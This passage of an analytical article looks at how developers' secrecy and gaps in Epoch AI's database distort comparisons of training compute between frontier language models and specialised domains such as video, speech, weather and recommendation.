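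The line for video generation ends at Movie Gen Video because Google and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute they used for the better generators they released afterward.

The same thing has now happened to the largest language models. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, although companies had kept opening larger data centres and releasing stronger models.

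Developers' secrecy distorts the chart more in some domains than in others. Epoch AI can often estimate an undocumented language model's compute from its benchmark scores, but it had fewer standardised scores for image and video models. The chart may therefore include an undocumented language model with an uncertain compute estimate but omit an undocumented video model.

All three causes affect speech to some degree. The listed compute totals stopped rising in 2020, but the list lacks Omnilingual ASR and several earlier large encoders. Most new recognisers start from a language model, and some companies that sell transcription don't describe their training.

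A developer can spend more on compute even when its final training run is smaller. OpenAI's annual spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but a chart of final runs would show a decline because GPT-5's was smaller.

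### Whether the pattern comes from the database

The differences between domains might reflect which models Epoch AI records rather than how much compute developers used, because its list of notable models is incomplete. Coverage is weakest for smaller training runs. Epoch AI says that at thresholds well below the frontier, such as 1e23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

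That is a serious problem for the specialised domains, because five of the ten records in the opening table are below 1e23 FLOP and two more are below 2e23. One missing model can change a field's apparent growth, as Omnilingual ASR does for speech.

The last column of that table gives a rough measure of how much missing models and different ways of counting distort the comparison. In the list's figures, Grok 4's lead ranges from 310-fold over video generation to 125-million-fold over recommendation, a 400,000-fold spread. With the higher figures, the lead ranges from about 50-fold to 12,500-fold, a 250-fold spread. Recommendation moves from last place to the middle, and robotics may move close to biology. Most of the apparent spread among specialised domains therefore comes from these two problems, and the ranking of those domains isn't reliable.

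Training runs that Epoch AI missed are much less likely to explain the lead of general models. Closing the gap in weather would require a missed run more than 10,000 times the size of Pangu-Weather's. A run as large as Grok 4's would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and occupy a leading data centre for weeks or months. Weather and biology researchers also have strong reasons to publish, and Epoch AI searched for biology, audio-generation and game-playing models above 1e25 FLOP and found none.

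Training compute for recommendation and driving models is less certain. The companies that build them own very large clusters, use the models in their own products and gain little by publishing details of the models. A recommender much larger than Meta's published ones could exist without appearing in any public source, though it would still have to return results within a fraction of a second.
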